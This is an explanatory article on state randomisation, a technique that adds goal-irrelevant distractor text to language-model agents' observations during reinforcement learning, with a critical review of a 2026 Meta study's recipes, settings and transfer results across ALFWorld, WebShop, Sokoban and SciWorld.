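# Adding goal-irrelevant content to a reinforcement-learning agent's observations to improve robustness

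## What an agent observes, and what makes part of it irrelevant

State randomisation is a technique for training AI agents by reinforcement learning. Developers add a small amount of irrelevant content to what the agent observes during training, without changing the task, the available actions or the rewards. Researchers at Meta introduced it for language-model agents in January 2026 and reported that agents trained this way did better in environments they had never trained in.

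### States, observations and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, its environment changes, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things are going. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's basic concepts, defines the state as a complete description of the world and the observation as one that may leave things out. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which receives the observation as text in its prompt and writes its next action as text.

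*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text game based on primary-school science. In one task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, then put it in a blue box if it does or a green box if it doesn't. When the agent walks into the kitchen, the observation is a short paragraph that lists a fridge, a closed cupboard, a stove, a thermometer reading 10 degrees, a bowl of fruit and some doors. The state holds much more, including the contents of the cupboard and the temperature of every object. The agent writes "pick up metal fork", and the simulator moves the fork to the agent's inventory. Later, in the workshop, the agent wires the fork into a circuit with a light bulb. The bulb comes on, so the agent puts the fork in the blue box and earns full marks.

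Researchers call such a task a partially observable Markov decision process. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard form. At each turn, the environment is in a state s and emits an observation o. The agent picks an action a based on the history of observations and actions. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and gives a reward r(s, a). Because neither P nor r depends directly on the observation, a developer can rewrite what the agent reads without changing the underlying task.

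Writers on reinforcement learning often use "state" where "observation" would be correct, as OpenAI notes. The Meta researchers do this too, which is why their technique is called state randomisation even though it changes only the observation.

### How training uses rollouts

The model that enters training, called the starting policy, can already read instructions and write plausible actions. During training, it attempts each task several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. In the Meta experiments, each training step used sixteen tasks with eight rollouts per task. The reward was 10 for a success and 0 for a failure, with 0.1 subtracted for each invalid action.

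A raw reward of 10 does not say much by itself, because on an easy task the policy would have earned it anyway. What training needs is the advantage: how much better an attempt went than the policy's average. Older methods train a second neural network to estimate that average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each attempt with the others in its group. If rollout i earns reward rᵢ, and r stands for all the rewards in the group, then its advantage is

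Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed and no action is invalid. The mean reward is 2.5 and the standard deviation about 4.33, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update then makes the text of the successful rollouts more probable and the text of the failures less so, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

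GRPO was developed for mathematics problems. It sampled 64 answers per question and gave every token in an answer the same advantage. With an agent, each sample is a rollout of up to 50 actions, so a pointless detour in a successful rollout gets the same advantage as the step that solved the task.

According to *Part I* (2025), comparison within a group keeps the learning signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. But if all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to tasks that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A lone success among eight rollouts has an advantage of about 2.65, compared with 1.0 for each success when half the group succeeds. GRPO is still used with right-or-wrong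 rewards, for example in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

### What counts as irrelevant

Content is goal-irrelevant if adding it to an observation does not change the transitions, the rewards or the best action for the current goal. A distractor is a piece of such content.

Added text meets the conditions on transitions and rewards almost automatically. If a developer edits only the text that the agent receives, the simulator still computes P and r from the original state. The condition on the best action is the main limit on what text can be added. It must concern the best action given everything the agent has observed so far, because the agent does not have the full state. Given the full state, no added sentence could change the best action, since the text does not affect where the fork is.

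Suppose the agent is still looking for the fork. The sentence "A painting hangs above the stove" is irrelevant. "There is a fork in the drawer" is relevant, whether or not it is true, because a sensible agent would now open the drawer first. Relevance also depends on the goal, so the bowl of fruit is irrelevant to finding the fork but relevant if the task is to find an apple.

Three other defects of observations are easy to confuse with irrelevant content. A corrupted observation damages content that the agent needs. In the workshop example, the line about the light bulb might be garbled, so that the agent cannot tell "on" from "off". A misleading observation replaces that content with something false. If the text reports the bulb as off while it is on, an agent that relies on the text puts the fork in the green box and fails. An incomplete observation leaves content out. Wang and colleagues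 built this into their game, where the agent cannot see objects in a closed cupboard until it opens the cupboard.

A distractor adds text to an observation but leaves everything the agent needs present and correct. This raises the perceptual load, the amount of content the agent must process to find what it needs. However, it is easy to add misleading text by accident. An invented second fork on the kitchen table, meant as harmless clutter, would send the agent after an object that does not exist.

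Whether content is irrelevant in this sense depends on the task, not on how a given model responds to it. A model may well choose a worse action because of an irrelevant sentence.

### The four test environments

The Meta experiments used four environments, all of which present the world as text.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. The agent types a search, opens product pages, selects options such as size or colour, and buys a product. The original reward ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase matches the request, whereas the Meta researchers gave a reward of either 10 or 0.

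Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In the text version, the observation lists the coordinates of the walls, boxes, targets and player on a six-by-six grid.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns simulated household chores into text games, with six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it in a given place. The agent first sees a list of the furniture, then observes only its present location and the effect of its last action. Much of the work is searching drawers and cabinets.

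SciWorld, short for ScienceWorld, is a game with 10 connected locations, 30 tasks and 25 kinds of action. Recent work, including *State2State* (2026), still trains agents in it. The game's designers already vary the contents of rooms at random, so a living room may contain a bookshelf, a painting or both. SciWorld therefore had some variation in irrelevant content before anyone inserted more.

### Two meanings of robustness

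Writers call an agent robust for two quite different achievements.

One kind of robustness is transfer to unseen domains, such as how well an agent trained in WebShop plays Sokoban. Researchers call a test in the training environment in-domain and a test in a different environment out-of-domain. The starting policy usually has some skill in all the environments, and training in one can erode its skill in the others, so a good out-of-domain result may mostly mean that the agent kept the skill it started with.

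The other is resistance to distractors at test time. This can be tested on the same task by comparing how the agent performs with clean observations, which contain no inserted distractors, and with cluttered ones.

An agent that resists distractors does not necessarily transfer well between environments, or vice versa. An agent that has learned to skip advertisements in a shop may have forgotten how to push boxes, and one that moves smoothly between environments without distractors may still be distracted by an advertisement. The Meta experiments measured transfer, so their results do not show how well the same agents resist distractors.

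Shridhar and colleagues test ALFWorld agents in "seen" and "unseen" rooms, and describe the unseen rooms as a test of out-of-distribution generalisation. In a study of transfer between environments, however, both tests are in-domain, because the unseen rooms are still part of ALFWorld.

### From cluttered tables to cluttered text

The practice of adding clutter to training data comes from robotics. In the 2010s, researchers could easily train a neural network on simulated images, but the images looked little like the real world. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) made the simulation more varied instead of more realistic. They randomised textures, lights and camera positions, and put between 0 and 10 distractor objects on a simulated table. They reasoned that, with enough variety, the real world might be just one more variation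 for the network. They trained a network to locate a particular object in these images and tested it on 480 webcam photographs of real tables.

Tobin and colleagues' network was accurate to about 1.5 centimetres. When they trained it without distractors, its average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. With the object alone on the table, the error rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 centimetres, well within the spread of the measurements. Training with distractors therefore made the network much more resistant to distractors, but contributed little if anything to the transfer from simulation to reality. Random image noise, a mild form of corruption, made almost no difference in either case. Because the network was an object detector trained on labelled images, with no rewards or actions, these results are a precedent for state randomisation but not evidence that it works.

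*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the frequent use of domain randomisation when the target domain is unknown, as it is for anyone who trains a general-purpose agent. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes an observation as o(x, e), where x stands for the relevant properties and e for the irrelevant ones. The hope behind domain randomisation is that, if the right answer does not depend on e, training across many values of e encourages the network to ignore it.

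*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes domain randomisation, which changes the simulator, from data augmentation, which changes the observation after the simulator has produced it. By that standard, state randomisation is a kind of data augmentation, despite its name.

Research on control from camera images treated distractors mainly as an obstacle. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) added random colours, moving cameras and video backgrounds to a standard set of simulated movement tasks without changing the physics. It called these distractions "part of the problem that the agent has to solve", unlike domain randomisation, which is part of the solution. Even the best methods, when trained without distractors, lost half their score when the video made up less than a tenth of the background. Training with distractors helped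 agents handle backgrounds and camera movement but not colour changes. More training videos improved performance on unfamiliar backgrounds only up to a point.

Of these distractions, the video backgrounds most resemble inserted text. A moving camera poses a different difficulty because it changes how the relevant body itself looks. *AD3* (2024) later made the backgrounds harder to ignore by using driving videos and a second moving body that resembled the one the agent controlled.

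Tobin and colleagues put extra objects on the simulated table because real tables would have extra objects on them. The Meta researchers who brought distractors to language-model agents in 2026 had a different purpose. A shopping agent trained among invented advertisements is meant to get better at household chores, which involve no advertisements.

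## How the irrelevant text is made and inserted

The Meta researchers write the insertion as a function, s′ = Augment(s, δ, ε), where s is the environment's latest observation, δ is a short fragment of irrelevant text, and ε, the noise volume, sets how much of that text is inserted. The output s′ is what the agent reads, not the environment's next state, which often has the same symbol.

At each turn of a rollout, the procedure runs like this:

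1. The simulator produces its normal observation.
2. The training code draws words at random from fixed lists, for example an object and an adjective.
3. It puts the words into a sentence template.
4. It inserts the sentence into the observation, and repeats the last two steps until it has added the amount that ε calls for.
5. The agent reads the longer text and writes an action, which the simulator carries out in the original state.

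All of this is string handling, so it costs almost nothing. It needs no second model and no change to the simulator.

The formal definition requires δ to come from content that does not interfere with the best policy for the goal. The function does not enforce this, so the requirement is met only if whoever writes the word lists chooses suitable words.

An observation is one part of a longer prompt. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) prints typical prompt templates for ALFWorld and WebShop, which contain the task, the number of steps taken, the two latest observations with the agent's actions, the current observation, and a list of currently permitted actions. The Meta prompts are laid out similarly. Distractors go into the observation, while the task and the list of permitted actions stay unchanged. If the code also keeps the altered text in the history, a distractor stays in the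 prompt for up to three turns.

### Borrowed text and text that fits the scene

A developer who knows little about an environment can insert text from a different one. The Meta researchers give the example of telling a household agent that "there is a monitor showing a shopping webpage" and then pasting in a random WebShop page. A list of shirts is unlikely to affect where the agent should look for a mug.

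If WebShop is also a test environment, borrowing its pages for training complicates a study of transfer, because the agent has had some exposure to WebShop even if it never attempted a shopping task there. Borrowing from an environment outside the test set would be cleaner.

A developer with slightly more knowledge can write text that belongs in the scene. For an agent told to slice an apple, the researchers suggest describing a fixture ("the wall is painted blue") or adding a redundant detail ("the apple is red"). This task is only an illustration, since Shridhar and colleagues left slicing out of ALFWorld.

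The researchers describe three recipes in detail, for ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, and all three take the scene-fitting approach. SciWorld has no recipe and served only as a test environment in this part of the study.

### The three recipes

In ALFWorld, the distractors are invented household objects. The code picks one of 28 object types, such as a bowl, a thermos or a napkin, and one of 19 descriptions, such as "cracked" or "covered in dust". ALFWorld names every object by type and number, so if the room already contains a bowl, the invented one gets an unused number. The code then puts both into a template such as "You notice a … that looks …" and inserts the sentence at a random position.

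Suppose that the agent's task is to put a hot mug in a cabinet, and that it has just walked to a countertop. A clean observation might read:

> You arrive at countertop 1. On the countertop 1, you see a apple 2, a butterknife 1, and a plate 1.

Here is the same observation at ε = 200, the lower of the two ALFWorld settings in the experiments, with the sentences filled in by hand from the researchers' lists:

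> You notice a bowl 3 that looks cracked. Near the sink, there is a towel 1 that is wet on the surface. You notice a jar 1 that looks sticky. You arrive at countertop 1. You notice a mug 2 that looks still warm. Near the sink, there is a lid 1 that is greasy. You notice a tray 1 that looks rusty. Near the sink, there is a can 1 that is tipped over. You notice a sponge 1 that looks dirty. You notice a thermos 1 that looks smudged. On the countertop 1, you see a apple 2, a butterknife 1, and a plate 1. Near the sink, there is a vase 1 that is covered in dust. You notice a fork 2 that looks slightly burnt. Near the sink, there is a pitcher 1 that is filled with water. You notice a napkin 1 that looks greasy. Near the sink, there is a plate 2 that is wrapped in foil. You notice a coaster 1 that looks sticky. You notice a basket 1 that looks dirty.

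The two original sentences are still there, word for word, but they now make up about an eighth of the text.

The WebShop recipe treats two types of page differently. A genuine page of search results lists ten products, according to Yao and colleagues, and the code adds up to ten more entries, a mix of advertisements and invented products. An advertisement combines a promotional phrase with a type of clothing, as in "staff favorite — shop knitwear today!", and is tagged as an ad. The template for an invented product combines a garment, a defect and a verdict, such as an overpriced tunic that is "likely unsuitable" or a hoodie with a broken zip that "cannot be selected".

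On a product's page, the code adds advertisements and invented details about the product, such as "machine wash cold" or "runs half size large". Some of these details have odd labels. For example, the return policy in one entry is listed as "soft fleece interior".

In Sokoban, the distractors are objects outside the puzzle. The real coordinates run from 0 to 5, so the code places a leaking pipe or a pile of rubble at higher ones. A typical line would be "(8, 3) shows a Leaking pipe (beyond the wall; unreachable)." These lines always come after the whole list of real walls, boxes and targets.

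### How much text the experiments added

Values of ε are not comparable between environments. The researchers suggest measuring noise volume in characters, but their formulas for ALFWorld and Sokoban treat ε as a number of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. They estimate 12 tokens per sentence in ALFWorld and 10 per line in Sokoban, so the code inserts ε/12 sentences or ε/10 lines, rounded down. An ε of 300 therefore gives 25 sentences in ALFWorld, and an ε of 80 gives 8 lines in Sokoban.

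In WebShop, ε is only a scaling factor. The number of extra entries on a results page is

k = min(⌊(ε/100) × α × 10⌋, 10)

where α is a second scaling factor, which the researchers set to 0.5 in their worked example. With that value, ε = 30 gives one extra entry and ε = 40 gives two. A product page gets ⌊ε/25⌋ invented details and ⌊ε/30⌋ advertisements, with a minimum of one each, which comes to one of each at both settings.

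The experiments started from two policies, Ckpt V1 and Ckpt V2. Ckpt V2 is Ckpt V1 after a short round of extra training on example actions from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives the settings for each. Its last column shows the length of the inserted text as a share of the average observation length, which the researchers measured as 1,572 characters in ALFWorld, 3,063 in WebShop and 3,114 in Sokoban. The shares are estimates based on typical sentences from the templates.

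| Environment | Starting policy | ε | Chance that a rollout is augmented | Text added to each observation | Share of average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Ckpt V1 | 300 | 100% | 25 sentences | about 75% |
| ALFWorld | Ckpt V2 | 200 | 50% | 16 sentences | about 50% |
| WebShop | Ckpt V1 | 30 | 100% | 1 entry on a results page; 1 detail and 1 ad on a product page | 1–2% |
| WebShop | Ckpt V2 | 40 | 50% | 2 entries on a results page; 1 detail and 1 ad on a product page | 2–3% |
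| Sokoban | Ckpt V1 | 80 | 100% | 8 lines | about 15% |
| Sokoban | Ckpt V2 | 80 | 50% | 8 lines | about 15% |

The researchers' description of the technique as adding small amounts of text fits WebShop, where the additions would be easy to miss, but not ALFWorld. Twenty-five sentences come to nearly 1,200 characters, enough to bring the average ALFWorld observation close to the length of one from SciWorld.

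Even these percentages understate the change, because the averages evidently count the whole prompt, including the standing instructions. The coordinates of a six-by-six Sokoban grid take up only about 400 characters, far fewer than the average of 3,114. Eight distractor lines of about 60 characters each therefore more than double the part of the prompt that describes the puzzle. In the countertop example, 16 sentences add about 750 characters to an observation of about 100.

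The large amount of irrelevant text in ALFWorld may reflect the researchers' advice to raise ε until success in the training environment drops. Because the ALFWorld and WebShop agents had very different amounts of irrelevant text to read, a difference between their results could come from that as easily as from the environment.

The researchers also give conflicting figures for how often the code inserted irrelevant text. In the main text, they describe augmenting each rollout with a probability of 50%, and credit this with helping to maintain performance in the training environment. Their table of settings lists 50% only for Ckpt V2. It lists 100% for Ckpt V1, which would mean that those agents never had a clean observation during augmented training. The table is more specific, so it probably better reflects what the researchers ran.

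If so, the two sets of runs differ in more than their starting policy. An ALFWorld agent that began from Ckpt V1 read 25 invented sentences in every observation. One that began from Ckpt V2 read 16 per observation in about half of its rollouts and none in the rest, for an average of 8. Because the Ckpt V2 runs make this choice at random for each rollout, a group of eight attempts at the same task nearly always includes rollouts with and without the invented sentences, and GRPO compares the two kinds with each other.

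### Whether the text is really irrelevant

The Meta experiments measured success rates, which cannot show whether each inserted sentence left the best action unchanged. Checking this requires comparing the word lists with each game's rules, and based on that comparison, some of the inserted text probably does change the best action.

The clearest problem is in ALFWorld, where an invented object can be of the same kind as the goal object. The list of invented objects includes knives, mugs, plates and bottles, all of which are goal objects in the example tasks that Shridhar and colleagues give. In the Meta researchers' own sample prompt, the task is to find two knives and put them in a drawer. Their recipe gives an invented knife a new number if the room already has one, but it doesn't exclude knives when the task is to find them. An agent looking for knives that reads "Near the sink, there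 is a knife 3 that is greasy" has good reason to go to the sink, but that knife doesn't exist.

If the code draws object types evenly and independently, a given type appears at least once in about 60% of sets of 25 sentences and about 44% of sets of 16. When a task's goal object is on the list, an agent trained with 25 sentences per observation would almost certainly meet a decoy mention of it within its first few observations.

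The descriptions can also mislead the agent. Some ALFWorld tasks call for a hot, cool or clean object, and the list of descriptions includes "still warm" and "dirty". In the countertop example, the agent needs a hot mug, and the altered text mentions a mug 2 that looks still warm. An agent that takes the text at face value would treat this as the most useful detail in the observation.

The list of permitted actions limits the damage. Since the simulator has no mug 2, the list never includes picking it up. An agent that tries anyway gets the reply "Nothing happens", loses a turn and receives the small penalty for an invalid action. Over many rollouts, it could learn to trust that an object exists only when the list includes an action involving it. That may be useful, but checking claims is different from ignoring clutter. To the extent that agents learned to do this, the ALFWorld runs tested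 misleading observations as well as irrelevant ones.

Other researchers have treated invented objects as a hazard. *HEAL* (2025) adds non-existent objects to an agent's task description to test whether the agent will hallucinate. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) argues more generally that no text inserted into ALFWorld can be guaranteed to be consistent with every future state, because any action may make a sentence about an object or location false.

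The code appends only lines that the simulator has already produced, from either the current observation or the previous one. It adds up to 900 characters, under a heading that labels the lines as a log of a particular step so that they do not read as claims about the present. It leaves out any line that restates the goal or the instructions. An automatic check then confirms that the permitted actions, transitions and rewards match those of a clean episode. The added lines give the agent more to read without telling it anything false. However, the agent practises skipping repeated text and gets no practice at judging whether new information matters.

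A developer can also make the distractor true by putting a real object in the simulated scene. *SafeBranch* (2026) does this to test agents, adding one extra object per task while keeping the goal and the reference solution fixed. The code moves the object if it would get in the way, for example to the floor when the task involves cooking on the stove. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) modifies ALFWorld itself, adding objects that resemble the target to test whether agents can tell them apart. In both cases the agent can walk up to the extra object. But the developer has to edit the simulator and check every placement, and this changes the state as well as the observation, so it is no longer state randomisation.

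In WebShop, the invented product details carry the most risk. The environment scores a purchase against a hidden list of attributes, which Yao and colleagues drew from real product titles and descriptions. If a shopper wants a machine-washable shirt, an inserted "machine wash cold" makes a shirt without that attribute appear to qualify. An agent that buys it earns nothing, because the Meta researchers gave no partial credit. "Runs half size large" could likewise persuade an agent to pick a smaller size than the shopper asked for. These clashes should be much rarer than the decoys in ALFWorld, since the code adds only one of fourteen possible details to each product page, and most of the fourteen would not matter to most shoppers.

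The other WebShop distractors and all the Sokoban ones have nearly the opposite weakness. They are safely irrelevant because they are labelled as such. The advertisements carry a tag, the templates for invented products include a warning, and every Sokoban line contains the word "unreachable". An agent could learn to skip any line with one of these labels without learning to judge relevance. In Sokoban, it could just stop reading at the end of the real list. Such a rule would not help in an environment where irrelevant content has no label. Training a second set of Sokoban agents on unlabelled distractors, scattered through the real list, would show whether the labels matter.

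## The hypothesis: agents trained on richer observations transfer better

State randomisation came from a comparison between training environments. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, the Meta paper that introduced the technique, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied which environments a developer should train an agent in without knowing where it will be used. They had noticed in early runs that scores in other environments fell as the score in the training environment rose. This loss is the "tax" in the title, and they looked for training environments that kept it low.

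They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in one of the four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. Each run lasted 150 training steps. They saved a copy of the model every 15 steps, averaged the success rates of the last four copies, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

### The two starting policies

A study of lost skills needs a starting policy with some skill to lose. Llama had almost no skill in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers first trained it in WebShop with 20 steps of reinforcement learning. This raised its WebShop success rate to 34.4%, and they used the resulting model, Ckpt V1, as the starting policy.

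SciWorld was harder, and the success rates of both Llama and Ckpt V1 stayed near zero there even after long reinforcement learning, because they had almost no successes to learn from. The researchers therefore made Ckpt V2 with a supervised warm-up, training the model for 100 steps to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and Ckpt V1's actions in ALFWorld and WebShop, in a ratio of 19:3:1. Ckpt V2 succeeded in 18.0% of SciWorld tasks.

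"Out-of-domain" is a loose label in this study because both starting policies had already trained in WebShop, and Ckpt V2's training had included examples from every environment except Sokoban.

The warm-up also affected which skills the agents kept. After training in Sokoban, agents that began from Ckpt V1 lost 56% of their success rate in WebShop, while those that began from Ckpt V2 lost 11%. The warm-up left out Sokoban, and after training in WebShop, the Ckpt V1 agents were as good at Sokoban as before, but the Ckpt V2 agents lost 36% of their success rate there.

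### What the agents kept

The table gives success rates in per cent. Figures in brackets are in-domain.

| Starting policy | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ckpt V1 | (before training) | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| | ALFWorld | (73.0) | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8 | (58.0) | 12.8 | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | (48.5) | – |
| Ckpt V2 | (before training) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
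| | ALFWorld | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 |
| | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) |

All twelve out-of-domain scores from Ckpt V2 fell after training. From Ckpt V1, four of the six fell and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less. When the researchers say one environment transfers better than another, they nearly always mean that its agents' scores fell less.

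### Two measures and a ranking

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environments that might explain why some agents lost less performance than others, and settled on two. One is perceptual load, which they call state information richness and measured as the average number of characters in the text the agent receives each turn. They considered this a fair measure because all four environments use compact wording in their observations.

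The other is planning complexity, the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions. They measured it as the average number of actions per attempt, counting every failed attempt as the maximum of 50 actions. Both averages come from 128 rollouts by Ckpt V2 in each environment.

To score transfer, they ranked the training environments on each test, with 1 for the best, and treated gaps of less than half a point as ties. An environment's score is the sum of its ranks, so lower is better. For example, the Sokoban agents trained from Ckpt V2 tied for first in ALFWorld and came second in both WebShop and SciWorld, giving Sokoban a score of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

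| Trained in | Average characters | Average actions | Ranking score, Ckpt V2 | Ranking score, both policies | In-domain gain, Ckpt V2 (points) | Average share of starting success kept, Ckpt V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 | – | 20.2 | 90% |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 | 7 | 35.7 | 84% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 | 10 | 28.7 | 73% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 | 10 | 60.6 | 68% |

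The last column follows from the paper's success rates but does not appear in the paper. It orders the environments the same way as the ranking and shows how large the differences are.

As the researchers read the results, the two best environments combine long observations with long tasks. WebShop has only the long observations, and ALFWorld has only the long tasks. They also argue that realism matters little, mainly citing results in SciWorld. Agents trained in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, scored 13.0% there, while those trained in ALFWorld scored 10.0%, even though ALFWorld seems the more natural preparation because both it and SciWorld involve finding objects and carrying them between places. Both groups had started at 18.0%. Agents trained in WebShop scored 13.8%.

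### How strong the pattern is

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). For n items, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. On the Ckpt V2 results, transfer puts the environments in the order SciWorld, Sokoban, WebShop, ALFWorld. Character count gives Sokoban, WebShop, SciWorld, ALFWorld. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 0.4. For trajectory length they add up to 4, so ρ = 0.6.

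Neither correlation is strong evidence, because each is based on only four environments. Four items can be ordered in only 24 ways, and nine of those would give a correlation of 0.4 or more. A measure unrelated to transfer would therefore match or beat character count 38% of the time, and trajectory length 21% of the time.

The Ckpt V1 results are no help to the richness hypothesis. Sokoban and ALFWorld, the environments with the most and the fewest characters, tie for best with a score of 2, and WebShop comes last with 4. The correlation with character count is zero. (Another of the researchers' tables gives 10.8% for a result listed above as 15.2%, the WebShop score of the ALFWorld agents. That would break the tie in Sokoban's favour.)

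Sokoban is the richest environment only if rereading the rules counts as perceptual load. The character counts seem to include the standing instructions, so most of Sokoban's total comes from a statement of the rules. In the researchers' sample prompts, the current observation is longer in both WebShop (more than 1,500 characters) and SciWorld (about 500) than in Sokoban.

Trajectory length mostly reflects how often the agent failed. Ckpt V2 succeeded in 14.1% of Sokoban tasks before training. If it failed equally often in the 128 rollouts, failures account for about 43 of the 44.0 actions in the average trajectory. The four trajectory lengths rank in the same order as the starting failure rates, so length may measure how bad Ckpt V2 was at each task rather than "planning complexity".

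The training environments are also hard to compare because agents skip the out-of-domain test in their own environment, so each group takes a different set of tests. SciWorld agents skip the SciWorld test, where the other agents kept only 68% of their starting success on average, while WebShop agents skip the WebShop test, where the others kept 87%. Ranking within each test reduces the problem, but each ranking still includes a different set of agents.

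It is fairer to compare two environments on only the two tests that both sets of agents took. Starting from Ckpt V2, agents trained on SciWorld match or beat the others in every such comparison, while agents trained on ALFWorld do worse than those trained on SciWorld or Sokoban on every shared test. WebShop agents do better than Sokoban agents on one shared test and worse on the other, and the same is true against ALFWorld agents. The top and bottom of the ranking therefore hold up, but WebShop's place is unclear.

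Sokoban and ALFWorld are the most useful pair for testing the richness hypothesis because their trajectory lengths are nearly equal, while their character counts differ by a factor of two. When training starts from Ckpt V2, agents trained on Sokoban score 3.5 points higher in WebShop and 3 points higher in SciWorld than agents trained on ALFWorld. When it starts from Ckpt V1, the two are level in WebShop, the only environment where both were tested.

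### Did the better agents simply learn less?

The amount agents improved in training fits the ranking better than either measure. The less an agent improved in its training environment, the better it kept its performance in other environments, with a correlation of 0.8. SciWorld agents gained 20.2 points in training and lost the least elsewhere, while ALFWorld agents gained 60.6 and lost the most. Training in SciWorld and Sokoban may have done less damage because it changed the agents less.

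Liu and colleagues saw this objection and tested it by training for longer. They extended training to 300 steps on Sokoban and 240 on SciWorld, by which point progress had levelled off, and compared the results with the original 150-step agents from WebShop and ALFWorld. From Ckpt V2, the Sokoban gain rose to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's. The SciWorld gain rose to 41.8, more than WebShop's but well short of ALFWorld's.

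| Trained in | Steps | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 150 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 | 5 |
| Sokoban | 300 | 17.5 | 36.9 | – | 9.7 | 6 |
| SciWorld | 150 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – | 3 |
| SciWorld | 240 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 11.8 | – | 5 |

The extra training lowered the share of starting success that the agents kept, from 84% to 77% for Sokoban and from 90% to 83% for SciWorld. Both agents still kept more than the WebShop and ALFWorld agents, so the amount learned explains part of the ranking but probably not all of it.

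The evidence from directly comparing Sokoban with ALFWorld is weaker. The Sokoban agents now gain at least as much in-domain as the ALFWorld agents, and from Ckpt V2 they still score higher in WebShop, at 36.9% against 30.5%. But in SciWorld they score 9.7% against 10.0%, so the lead that was the researchers' main example disappears. From Ckpt V1, the two remain level in WebShop, at 15.8% and 15.2%. Only the WebShop result from Ckpt V2 now supports the claim that Sokoban transfers better than ALFWorld for a reason other than learning less.

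### What other studies of transfer found

Other researchers ran similar comparisons in 2026 and often saw gains where the Meta team saw losses. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). Scores in unseen environments rose by an average of 3.32 points for the smaller model and 3.44 for the larger. Gains in the training environment were far bigger, such as 79 and 65 points in ALFWorld.

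Both studies measured how training in ALFWorld affects WebShop scores, the only pair of environments they share. The larger Qwen model's score rose from 28.6 to 34.3, while the Llama agents' score fell from 34.4 to 15.2 in one case and from 38.3 to 30.5 in another. The most likely reason for the difference is that Xi and colleagues began with unmodified models, while the Meta team began with models that had just learned WebShop and could easily forget it. This is a guess, because the model families and prompts also differ.

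Their results also give good reason not to read much into a ranking from a single model. TextCraft was the worst of the five training environments for the smaller Qwen model, with an average loss of 0.66 points in other environments, but the best for the larger one, with a gain of 6.65. The Meta ranking also comes from a single model, with 8 billion parameters.

The study provides little evidence about perceptual load. Xi and colleagues did not measure or vary the length of observations, and they attribute their results to differences in background knowledge and in the format of observations and actions. The most relevant evidence is their analysis of failures in WebShop, where another model sorted the errors by type. Errors from losing track of the situation made up 4.3% of failures for agents trained in WebShop and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the agents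 trained elsewhere struggled to pick out what mattered from so much text. That fits the hypothesis that agents learn to cope with long observations, but it doesn't show that this skill transfers.

Their largest loss came from training on BabyAI, which cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. They attribute the drop to BabyAI's list of valid actions at every turn, which they think the agent came to depend on. A student project at Stanford removed the list during training and found no change in transfer to ALFWorld, but its small model scored about 1% there throughout, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

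Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, studied agents that work through a computer's command line. They sorted training tasks into eight domains, such as debugging, security and data processing, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all eight or on fewer. On about 300 held-out tasks from all the domains, the model solved 32.3% before reinforcement learning. It solved 53.9% after training on eight domains, 55.2% after six, 53.6% after four and 49.2% after two. The two domains were debugging and system tasks, yet the model's score on data tasks rose from 29.2% to 47.7%.

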